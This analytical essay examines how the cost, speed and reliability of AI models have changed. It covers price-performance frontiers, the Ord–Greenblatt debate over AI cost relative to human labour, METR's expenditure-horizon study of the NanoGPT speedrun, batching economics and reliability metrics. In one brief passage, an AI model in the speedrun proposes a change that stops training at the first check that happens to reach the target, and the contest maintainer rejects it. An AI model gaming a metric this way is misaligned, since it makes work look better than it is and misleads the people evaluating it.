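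The missing 0.62 logits is 0.57 multiplied by 1.09. The first number is the increase in score, in logits, that went with a tenfold higher price. The second is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly rise in prices among the undominated models, which was about 12-fold. (The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm, but its regressions are consistent with each other only in base ten.) Because the second number measures price growth, the share depends on how fast companies raised spending in this period. It would have been zero if prices had stayed flat, even if extra spending could have raised scores a lot.

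The paper also compares the record-setting models' gain of 1.00 with the undominated models' gain of 0.68 at constant price. By that comparison, spending accounts for about a third of the gain. But among the record-setting models alone, holding price constant makes no difference to their gain.

Seven models are too few to show that spending didn't matter, because regressions on so few points can mislead in either direction. Among the five record-setting models on AIME, a tenfold higher price went with a score 1.5 logits lower, which taken at face value would mean that spending more made models worse at mathematics.

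Scores at a fixed budget provide a check that doesn't require a regression. On GPQA-Diamond, the best score available below a fixed cost levelled off while the best score at any cost kept rising, which supports the claim that spending mattered on that benchmark. The budget made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. At one point, a $0.10 run on AIME matched the score of a $1 run from about three months earlier.

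Even a perfect regression could show only that half the progress is associated with higher prices, not that higher spending alone produced it. Reasoning models cost more because they generate more text, but the extra text improves their results because their developers trained them to use it. An older model with the same budget might have gained little. The regression attributes the joint effect of training and spending to price, although neither would have produced it alone. Prices also include profit margins, and a company may charge more for a model because it scores well.

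### Why other estimates differ

Published rates of price decline range from about threefold to 900-fold a year. Some of this spread comes from statistical choices unrelated to AI. For example, the score regression above also implies a rate of price decline. For the score to stay constant over a year, the base-10 logarithm of the price has to fall by 0.68/0.57 = 1.19, or 16-fold in price. The price regression gave 5.3-fold for the same 53 points because it treats the scatter of models around the trend as noise in their prices, while the score regression treats it as noise in their scores. Both prices and scores are noisy, so a range of 5-fold to 16-fold is a fairer summary for GPQA-Diamond than 5.3-fold.

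Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at Epoch AI reported the highest figures in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). For six benchmarks, they found the cheapest model above a given score at each date and fitted a trend to its price per token. The fitted price declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The steepest was based on only four models, all released between May and December 2024. Over those seven months, the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. The 900-fold figure extrapolates that decline to a full year.

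Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models because their long answers make prices per token misleading. This kept the comparison fair but removed the models whose token use had grown most. When they rechecked six trends using the cost of the whole evaluation, the largest change was in a trend where the cost fell 200-fold per year instead of 400-fold. Counting tokens therefore explains only part of the difference between their results and those of Gundlach and colleagues, who also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark and a later starting date.

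Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is more cautious than its earlier estimate, which it describes as less than ideal evidence, partly because developers may have tuned cheap models to well-known benchmarks. It now estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%, and in December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more each, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

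List prices have fallen much more slowly than the price of reaching a fixed score. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that prices per token halved every 1.1 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, while flagship prices showed almost no steady trend. Du defined the tiers mainly by price, so a model that becomes cheap enough moves to a lower tier instead of pulling down the average of its previous tier. These figures track what companies charge for each class of product without adjusting for quality, and a flagship buyer in 2026 gets a far better model than a flagship buyer did in 2023.

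Erol and colleagues measured how fast the frontier cost-of-pass, the lowest expected cost of a correct answer, fell between May 2024 and February 2025. It halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. These rates equal yearly falls of about 24-fold and 3-fold. However, their curve levels off at a minimum cost, and the halving times apply only to the part of the cost above that minimum, so extrapolating them over several years would exaggerate the savings.

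They also recalculated the frontier without each type of model and found that the savings came from different types of new model on different tasks. Without reasoning models, a correct AIME answer would have cost over five times as much. Without small, cheap models, it would have cost almost the same, but adding two-digit numbers would have cost about 15 times as much. Taking a majority vote among several answers didn't lower the cost on any of their six benchmarks.

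Other estimates concern the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Ho and colleagues, in the paper behind the Epoch index, found that the training computation later models used to match earlier ones fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 per year, with a median of about 10. They considered this method unreliable because they had little data. The results also depend heavily on which model reaches a level first. If that model's training run was unusually wasteful, the next efficient model will make progress look much faster than it was.

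Training a model with less computation doesn't make it cheaper to use by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that computation per token grows with the square root of training computation. Under that rule, a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 3.2 times less per token, which matches their estimate for algorithms. The match may be a coincidence, because the rule doesn't account for how many tokens a model generates, and developers often train small models for longer than the rule assumes.

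### Where open-weight models stand

In November 2025, open-weight models held most of the low-cost and middle parts of the GPQA-Diamond frontier, while closed models held most of the top. Among open-weight models, mixture-of-experts models did best at moderate and high costs. Models that use all their parameters for every token were cheapest at low scores, but their scores levelled off at about 60%. Mixture-of-experts models also tended to be newer, so their design may not be the reason for their lead.

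Comparing only the best models gives a different impression, because it ignores this cheap part of the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't train on private questions, even by accident, so the longer lag probably better predicts how far behind open models are on new tasks. A buyer who can't afford the best closed model may still lose nothing by choosing an open one.

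### Models from the second half of 2026

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 long command-line tasks, allowing three hours per task. The table shows the six models that solved the most tasks. A task counts as solved if the model earns at least 95% of the marks.

| Model | Weights | Average cost per task attempted | Tasks solved | On the frontier |
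|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan hy4 | open | $3.71 | 15 | yes |
| GLM-5.3 | open | $18.83 | 12 | no |
| Kimi K3 | open | $32.09 | 17 | yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | $37.31 | 15 | no |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $67.60 | 32 | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | $397.16 | 37 | yes |

As in 2025, open-weight models are at the cheap end of the frontier and closed ones are at the top. Kimi K3 is on the frontier only if partial marks count. Several of the benchmark's creators work at Tencent, which makes hy4, so an independent test of that model would be useful.

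Setting the record also kept getting more expensive. GPT-6 Astra cost almost six times as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July. It used only 18% more tokens, so nearly all of the difference came from the higher price per token. Its five-task lead is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

These costs are too high because they leave out the discount for stored input. GPT-6 Astra's cost implies that almost all of its 39.4 million tokens per task were input, priced at $10 per million. At the stored-input price of $1 per million, the same task could cost as little as $43. The other models' costs would also fall, by amounts that depend on their discounts.

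Prices at a fixed score kept falling as well. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, it was the cheapest model in the test that could solve at least 15 tasks, at an average of about $32 per attempted task. Six weeks later, hy4 solved 15 at an average of $3.71 per attempted task, almost nine times less. With failed attempts included, each solved task cost about $145 with Kimi K3 and $19 with hy4. Two models are too few to calculate a trend from, since extending either drop over a year would give an implausible decline of more than a millionfold.

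A comparison within one company gives a more mixed result. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model from July, with GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Luna cost a fifth as much per token. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 7 of 10 benchmarks of agent and professional work, but on only 9 of the 23 benchmarks overall. On a test of recalling details from long texts, it scored 41% against GPT-5.5's 82%. Provided Luna didn't use many more tokens, the flagship's performance became much cheaper for some uses, but not for work that depends on recalling details from long texts.

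Kaliaperumal also found that every setting of Terra, the middle model in the GPT-5.6 family, was dominated on cost and score by a setting of Luna or the top model, Sol. A new model can therefore be released without moving the frontier.

The 2026 results continue the earlier trends, with old scores getting cheaper to match and records getting more expensive to set. They don't yet show whether the rate has changed, because each comparison covers only a few weeks or a few models. Testing that would require repeating the regression on the same benchmarks with 2026 prices, but GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified may no longer be hard enough to measure the newest models' gains.

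## Comparing AI spending with the cost of human work

Each year the best models cost more to run, but they also do longer tasks. Spending $50 on a task is expensive if a person could do it in ten minutes, but cheap if it would take them a week. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagree about whether recent progress depends on spending that can't keep growing.

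### Ord's argument

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), starts from METR's time horizons and argues in five steps.

1. METR's headline horizons show the best a model can do with generous spending, without showing what that costs.
2. Spending has probably grown exponentially too. Over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in parameters and 100,000-fold in tokens per task, although better methods offset part of this.
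3. If costs grow as fast as horizons, AI stays at the same multiple of human cost. If they grow faster, the leading models become less competitive with people.
4. On a METR chart of horizon against spending, models with longer horizons tended to have a higher hourly cost.
5. Part of the horizon trend therefore comes from unsustainable spending, and practical use will fall further and further behind it.

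"Hourly cost" here means the cost of doing a task at the model's 50% horizon, divided by the hours a person would need. If a task that takes a person two hours costs $20 to run, the hourly cost is $10, however quickly the model finishes.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates two reasons for a rising bill.

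1. A model may cost more to run because it does larger tasks, or because it spends more relative to what a person would cost on the same task.
2. Larger tasks cost more for people too. Time horizons measure tasks in human time, so a task twice as long costs twice as much human labour by definition.
3. Models probably follow a similar line on shorter tasks, until extra spending starts to help less.
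4. Better models mostly extend that line to longer tasks.
5. Progress along the line leaves AI's share of human cost unchanged, so it can continue without making AI less competitive.

Greenblatt therefore plots horizons against AI cost as a fraction of human cost. The essay's curves are invented, and steps 3 and 4 are expectations about real models. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

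Suppose last year's model did one-hour tasks, this year's does ten-hour tasks, and people earn $100 an hour.

| Case | Human cost | AI cost | AI's share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year, one-hour task | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| This year, ten-hour task, constant share | $1,000 | $50 | 5% |
| This year, ten-hour task, rising share | $1,000 | $500 | 50% |

If AI's cost stayed a constant share of the human cost, spending rose tenfold and AI is as good value as before. Another tenfold increase would bring the cost of a hundred-hour task to $500, compared with $10,000 for a person. If the share grew, spending rose a hundredfold, and another hundredfold increase would bring the cost of the same task to $50,000, five times as much as a person.

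These are costs per attempt. If half the attempts fail and the buyer gives the failed tasks to a person, the ten-hour task costs an average of $50 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550 with the constant share. With the rising share, it costs $500 + $500 = $1,000, so the buyer saves nothing. At a 50% success rate, AI stops saving money once an attempt costs 50% of what a person would charge, even if checking the work is free.

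Ord and Greenblatt disagree less than they appear to. Ord's hourly cost already allows for larger tasks, and dividing it by a person's hourly pay gives Greenblatt's share. The main question is whether that share has been rising.

### Estimates of the share

Ord read two points off each model's curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. The "saturation point" is where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour, and the shares in the last column are relative to that rate.

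| Model | Point on its curve | Hourly cost | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | start of its plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3 | sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3 | full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 292% |

For GPT-5, the required budget rises from about $10 for 45-minute tasks to $240 for two-hour tasks, so tasks 2.7 times as long need about 25 times the money.

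The comparison between models is weaker. Ord noticed that OpenAI's models looked suspiciously expensive and that METR had estimated their prices from o1's, so their true costs may be several times lower. The high figures in the table come from these models. Ord also had few models to work with and didn't plot hourly cost against release date.

Greenblatt also objected that METR's curves aren't Pareto frontiers, and Ord agreed. The curves show what an agent would have achieved if stopped early, but the same agent might do much better if told from the start that its budget was small.

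The budgets also overstate what a typical task costs. METR fits a horizon to tasks of many lengths, so a few expensive successes on eight-hour tasks can lengthen a two-hour horizon. The spending limit must be high enough to pay for those successes, and Ord's method then divides that limit by two hours to get an hourly cost.

A more detailed analysis, linked from Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, avoids this by estimating the cost of each run in METR's public data. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. Across successive leading models, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would cost, with no upward trend. Horizons still doubled about every three months when a run counted as a success only if it cost less than 1/32 of the human price.

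Successful runs are probably cheaper than average, so the 3% is likely too low. Including failed runs raised the figure for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but changed it little for most other models. For the models it covers, this is better evidence than Ord's chart, and it supports Greenblatt's view.

It doesn't establish what has happened since. On the long command-line tasks in the previous section, GPT-6 Astra cost almost six times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, before discounts for stored input, so its share of human cost was also almost six times as high. That looks more like the rise Ord describes.

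Ord also wrote that sweet spots and saturation points can become more expensive, in total and per hour, even when a new model's curve dominates the old one. The claim about hourly cost holds for saturation points but not for sweet spots. Suppose an old model levels off at one-hour tasks for $10, while a new model does 1.5-hour tasks for $10 and levels off at four-hour tasks for $100. The hourly cost at saturation rises from $10 to $25, although the new model is better at every budget. The sweet spot is where a model's hourly cost is lowest. A model that does longer tasks at every budget has a lower hourly cost at every budget, so its lowest hourly cost must be lower too.

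### How well human time measures a task

Any such share also depends on the estimate of human cost. In METR's data, the human times come from few attempts, and some are guesses for tasks that no person completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons with this uncertainty included. If all the human times are off by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An AI share estimated at 5% could then be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every recalculation, so a trend in the share is more reliable than its level.

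A trend can still mislead, because the time a task takes humans doesn't consistently match its difficulty for AI. By Fithian's estimates, 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones, although they take fifteen times as much human labour. If a model moved from the short tasks to the longer ones, its cost could therefore fall sharply as a share of human cost, even though the tasks were not much harder for it. Greenblatt concedes that human cost isn't a fundamental unit but defends it because it tracks economic usefulness.

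Many evaluations publish no human cost. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on long AI research tasks, reports average costs per task from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 scored almost as well as Opus for $16.50. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, $89.90 pays for 45 minutes of work. On a task that would take the engineer eight hours, Opus would cost about 9% as much as the engineer, and GPT-5.5 would cost under 2%.

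### Will future gains cost more to use?

Ord has another reason to expect running costs to rise, which is that reinforcement learning scales poorly. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and its developers reinforce whatever earned a high score. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it takes 10,000 times more computation for this training to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. If so, scaling up such training will soon become impractical, and most further gains from reasoning models will have to come from longer reasoning. Developers can spread the cost of training over all their users, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every task.

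The estimate comes largely from OpenAI's charts of o1's performance on a mathematics competition. According to Epoch AI, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training curve is therefore roughly half as steep. If it is exactly half as steep, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute takes two hundredfold increases in reinforcement learning, or 100² = 10,000 times as much. Using the rounded scores instead gives 100^(60/33), or about 4,300, so the estimate is rough.

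Epoch AI also objects that the charts have few points and no numbers on their computation axes, and that better training methods have probably made the curve steeper since. Its main reply is that high running costs don't last. If a task costs $50,000 when AI can first do it and the price falls tenfold a year, the fast end of Epoch's range, the task costs $500 two years later. This helps a buyer who can wait, but one who always wants the longest tasks AI can do will keep paying the high early prices.

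### Four human-based measures

METR's July 2026 review defines several ways to compare whole curves. Let sₐ(x) be the score AI reaches with spending x, sₕ(x) the score a person reaches with the same spending, and sₕ⁻¹(s) the least a person must spend to reach score s.

Suppose engineers are speeding up a program. Each 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human labour, while spending x dollars on AI yields an improvement of √x/10 percent.

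| AI spending | Improvement | Human cost of the same improvement | Saving | Human cost divided by AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1% | $1,000 | $900 | 10 |
| $400 | 2% | $2,000 | $1,600 | 5 |
| $2,500 | 5% | $5,000 | $2,500 | 2 |
| $10,000 | 10% | $10,000 | none | 1 |
| $40,000 | 20% | $20,000 | −$20,000 | 0.5 |

METR's measures give different summaries of this table.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
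|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent spending for AI budget b | sₕ⁻¹(sₐ(b)) | $2,000 if b is $400 |
| Expenditure horizon | the largest x at which sₐ(x) ≥ sₕ(x) | $10,000 |
| Saving relative to a human | the maximum over x of sₕ⁻¹(sₐ(x)) − x | $2,500 |
| Human-relative cost at score s | sₕ⁻¹(s) / sₐ⁻¹(s) | 2 for a 5% improvement |

Dividing human-equivalent spending by an hourly wage gives human-equivalent time. If AI spends $400 to get a result that would cost $2,000 in human work, then at $100 an hour the human-equivalent time is 20 hours. This measure uses more information than checking whether AI passes a fixed mark, such as the score a person reached in eight hours. But it requires the human curve over a wide range, it changes with the AI budget, and it is undefined once AI scores higher than any person can.

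The expenditure horizon removes the need to choose a budget, because it is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. It has no finite value if AI is more cost-effective at every budget. It is also unstable when the two curves rise at similar rates. In the example, if human labour became 10% more expensive, the horizon would rise by 21%, from $10,000 to $12,100. If AI's improvement grew with spending to the power of 0.9 instead of with its square root, the same 10% increase would multiply the horizon by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

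The expenditure horizon can also make AI look more valuable than it is. In the example, a sensible buyer would stop paying for AI at $2,500, because each further dollar would buy more improvement from a person. By that point, AI has saved the buyer $2,500, a quarter of the horizon. The saving formula assumes that people can find further improvements as easily after AI has made its own as before. If AI's lead over people kept growing with spending, the saving would have no maximum.

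Human-relative cost is the only one of the four measures that METR expects to remain useful when AI outperforms people at every budget. It is the reciprocal of Greenblatt's share, so a share of 5% corresponds to a ratio of 20. It can be calculated only for a score that both AI and people reach, and it may vary a great deal with the score chosen. In the example, it falls from 10 at a 1% improvement to 1 at a 10% improvement. A single ratio describes the whole comparison only if AI is cheaper by the same factor at every score.

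### The expenditure horizon on NanoGPT

METR (2026) applied the expenditure horizon to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight specified chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. These records took about 142 hours and gave a total improvement of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion. It estimated an average of 10 hours per 1%, but had underestimated the hours for the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied the average by a correction factor of 1.58 to get about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per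 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The true cost may be much higher because METR left out the roughly 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on thinking and discussion across 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work on the six records. METR also left out computing costs, but these were small, at $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor across all their records.

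METR then gave six AI models the code of record 78, from March 2026, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and experiments, with access to 32 chips. Because training times vary by chance, METR re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times, and the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table shows the best two under three assumptions about the human cost of a 1% improvement.

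| Model | Confirmed improvement | Horizon at $1,000 per 1% | Horizon at $2,500 per 1% | Horizon at $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

METR describes the ranking as roughly stable, but it reverses under the lowest assumption, and Opus's horizon varies 120-fold. The $14,400 figure is also above the spending limit, so it depends on what the model would have done with more money. The confirmed improvements are more reliable results. At METR's central rate, a 1.5% improvement is worth about $3,750 of human labour.

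The contest's maintainer would have accepted only changes that produced about 60% of Opus's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and described most of them as "fiddling with knobs". One rejected change stopped training at the first check that happened to reach the target. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model found by examining how long each training step took.

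Even if AI beats a person with a budget of $1,000, running it twice would not double the gain. METR's explanation is that AI can find only some types of improvement. Once it has found the easy ones, further spending brings little, while people can still find others. Record 78 already included some AI-made improvements, which may have left fewer for the tested models to find.

Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have left out most of the cost. The analysis that put AI's cost at about 3% of human cost counted only tokens. That method suits many software tasks, but it could greatly understate the cost of research that needs large experiments.

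METR estimates that people put about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000, into the contest, and concludes that AI working alone has had little effect on progress in the contest. The study didn't measure people working with AI, who might do better than either alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study also left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so its dollar figures describe an earlier generation of models.

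## Adding speed and reliability

A frontier that plots only score against cost doesn't show whether an answer takes five seconds or five minutes, or whether a model fails the same tenth of its tasks on every run or a different tenth each time. Many users would pay more to avoid the wait or the uncertainty.

### Three measures of speed

Time to first token is the wait before any output appears, and tokens per second is the rate at which output then arrives. Time to finish covers the whole wait:

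time to finish = time to first token + tokens written / tokens per second.

A model can process its whole input in parallel, so the time to first token depends mainly on how fast the chips calculate. It then writes its output one token at a time, and its speed depends mainly on how fast the chips read their memory. The two stages differ enough that some companies run them on separate chips, as Feng, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier*, a paper on simulating the systems that run models.

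The invented models G and H use 1,000 and 20,000 tokens for the same task. Suppose all of these are output tokens and the models generate them at the following speeds.

| Measure | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Tokens per second | 50 | 200 |
| Time to finish | 22 seconds | 100.5 seconds |

H is four times as fast on each of the first two measures but takes more than four times as long to finish. If its first 19,000 tokens are hidden reasoning, the user waits over a minute and a half to see any of the answer.

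As with price, speed improves for old abilities, while the newest may take longer. Hill-Smith and Cameron (2025), in *Trends Across the AI Frontier*, a talk on the tests run by Artificial Analysis, reported that GPT-4 produced about 40 tokens per second in 2023 and that models of similar ability exceeded 300 two years later. But GPT-4.1 took a median of 4.7 seconds to give a complete 500-token answer, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, took over 40 seconds at high effort. On their set of benchmarks, o4-mini also wrote about ten times as many tokens as GPT-4.1, which would more than cancel a 7.5-fold rise in speed.

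Delays add up when an agent has to wait for each call to finish before making the next. Thirty calls take five minutes at 10 seconds each, but 30 seconds at one second each. That difference could decide whether a company can use the agent while a customer waits on the phone. METR doesn't publish exactly how long agents take on its tasks, because the times vary so much with the host and the agent program. A speed figure therefore describes a model on a particular service.

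### Why one model has many prices and speeds

A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to write a token. One reading can serve many users, so companies process requests in batches to lower the cost per user. The chip must also separately read each user's stored context, which is the intermediate results it keeps from the text so far.

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and reads 3,200 gigabytes per second. The model's parameters take up 16 gigabytes and each user's context takes up one. With b users, the chip needs (16 + b)/3,200 seconds to generate one token for each of them.

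| Users in the batch | Data read per round | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 GB | 188 | $2.95 |
| 4 | 20 GB | 160 | $0.87 |
| 16 | 32 GB | 100 | $0.35 |
| 48 | 64 GB | 50 | $0.23 |

All four settings are on the price-speed frontier of a single model. Going from one user to four cuts the cost by 71% and slows each user by only 15%. Going from 16 to 48 cuts the cost by just a third and halves each user's speed.

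Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, builds a theoretical model of such frontiers. In the simplest case, with short texts and a single chip, the larger of two times sets the pace:

time per token = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C).

The first term is the time to read N parameters of p bytes each at B bytes per second. The second is the time to do two operations per parameter for each of b users, at C operations per second. Adding users doesn't slow the service until the two terms are equal, at b = p × C/(2 × B). For Nvidia's H100 chip and two-byte parameters, that is about 300 users. Beyond that point, more users slow the service without lowering the cost per token, so one batch size is best for both speed and cost. A trade-off between them appears with long contexts, as in the table, and when a company splits a model across several chips.

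Splitting the model across more chips lets each chip read fewer parameters, but the chips must then exchange results, which takes longer as their number grows. Past a certain number, adding another chip makes the model slower, so paying for more chips no longer buys speed. Erdil derives a rule of thumb that the shortest possible time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Starting from 400 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion parameters, the rule predicts 135 for 70 billion and 56 for 405 billion, which matched the speeds of the fastest hosts using Nvidia chips in 2024.

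Which point a company offers depends on how much its customers value speed. Erdil assumes that a token's value is proportional to its speed raised to a power α, so the company picks the setting with the highest ratio of speedᵅ to price. In the table, that setting is 48 users if α is 0, 16 if it is 1 and 4 if it is 3. Erdil needed an α of about 3 to match real offers, which implies that doubling the speed makes a token worth eight times as much. This is a rough fit to a simplified model, but it suggests that a frontier without speed leaves out something buyers care about.

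Speed can also improve while cost and score stay the same. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The method for rejecting drafted tokens keeps the large model's output probabilities unchanged. If the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B becomes 66% faster at the same cost per token, and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast. Across three generations of Nvidia chips, the calculated speed at a fixed cost rose by only about 25% per generation.

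### When a slower offer looks like progress

Suppose that last year a host sold the model in the table at cost, for $0.87 at 160 tokens per second. This year a second host sells the same model for $0.23 at 50 tokens per second. A chart of score against price shows the price of that score falling almost fourfold, although both hosts use the same chip and software. The price fell only because the second host serves 48 users per chip instead of four.

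Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price for each model, so their estimates of falling prices would count a cheaper but slower service as progress. It is unknown how much of the measured fall came from slower service. This method can also miss progress, because the chart doesn't change when a host doubles its speed at the same price.

With speed as a third axis, neither offer dominates the other, so both stay on the frontier. Comparing prices under a time limit usually gives a clearer answer. If an agent makes 30 consecutive calls and writes 1,000 tokens in each, the fast host finishes in about three minutes for 2.6 cents, and the slow one takes ten minutes and costs 0.7 cents. Only the fast host meets a five-minute limit, so the price hasn't fallen for a user with that limit. The price has fallen for a job that can run overnight, but the saving comes from a new choice of service rather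 than better technology.

Engineers who run models apply similar filters, with limits on the time to first token and the time per later token. Feng and colleagues show that the result of such a filter can be unreliable near a limit. In their example, the set-up selected using one simulator for Llama 3.1 8B on 16 chips met the limits in simulation but missed them on the real system. Anyone who filters by speed should therefore measure it on the real service.

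### Four measures of reliability

The usual benchmark score is average success, which can hide how hard it is to succeed repeatedly. If a system succeeds on 90% of runs and failures are independent, its chance of succeeding ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At 99% per run, the chance is 90%.

Repeating one task ten times is different from doing ten separate tasks. Suppose model L always solves 90 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 10, while model M solves each of the 100 tasks 90% of the time.

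| Measure | L | M |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved on all of ten tries | 90% | 35% |
| Tasks solved on at least one of ten tries | 90% | almost 100% |
| Chance of completing ten different tasks in a row | 33% | 35% |

L is much better for someone who repeats the same few tasks and can learn which ones to avoid. M is better for someone who can retry and tell when an attempt has succeeded. They are about equally poor for a chain of ten different tasks.

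Researchers call the measure in the second row pass^k and the one in the third row pass@k, where k is the number of tries. An early use of pass^k was in τ-bench (2024), in which an agent serves simulated customers who want to change bookings or get refunds.

Real models fall between L and M. In METR's six runs of each task, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each mixed task on each try, its average success rate would be 50%, and it would succeed on all six tries on about 34% of tasks. Raising the average to the sixth power would give only 1.6%. This method can therefore greatly understate how often a model will repeat a success on the same task.

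*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure reliability separately from average success. It proposes twelve measures. The one for consistency of outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. A task the agent always or never solves counts as 1, and one it solves half the time counts as 0. L scores 1 and M scores 0.64. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score means little without the average success rate.

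To test the effect of rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase each task in five ways and divided the agent's accuracy on these versions by its accuracy on the originals. Many agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats but did worse when requests were reworded. The drops were larger on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research tasks, than on τ-bench, probably because τ-bench allows few actions, while misreading a GAIA question can send the agent on an entirely different search. The ratio is capped at 1, so chance gains can't offset chance losses, and even an agent indifferent to wording would tend to score slightly below 1.

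The last measure is how bad the failures are. A wrong date format and a deleted customer database both count as one failed task. Rabanser and colleagues calculate

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. An agent with minor violations in 10% of tasks and one with severe violations in 2.5% both score 0.975, though most companies would much prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep this score out of their overall average and treat any deterioration as a matter for hard limits.

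### Has reliability kept up with average scores?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only slightly overall, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcomes still varied considerably between runs, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

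The models became better at estimating how often they succeed, but not consistently better at predicting which answers are wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has the correct average, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. On GAIA, the models' ability to tell successes from failures stagnated or declined.

The overall score probably understates the improvement that users would notice. It includes whether the agent takes the same steps in the same order, which matters for audits but not for someone who only needs the result. It also includes resistance to tool failures and format changes, where most models were already close to the maximum.

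Consistency can fall even when a model improves. Suppose an old model always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest. Its successor always solves the same 60, solves 20 others half the time and never solves the last 20. The average success rate rises from 60% to 70% without falling on any task, but consistency falls from 1 to 0.8.

Time horizons at 50% and 80% success provide evidence for faster improvement. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for the first two models in the table, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the rest.

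| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
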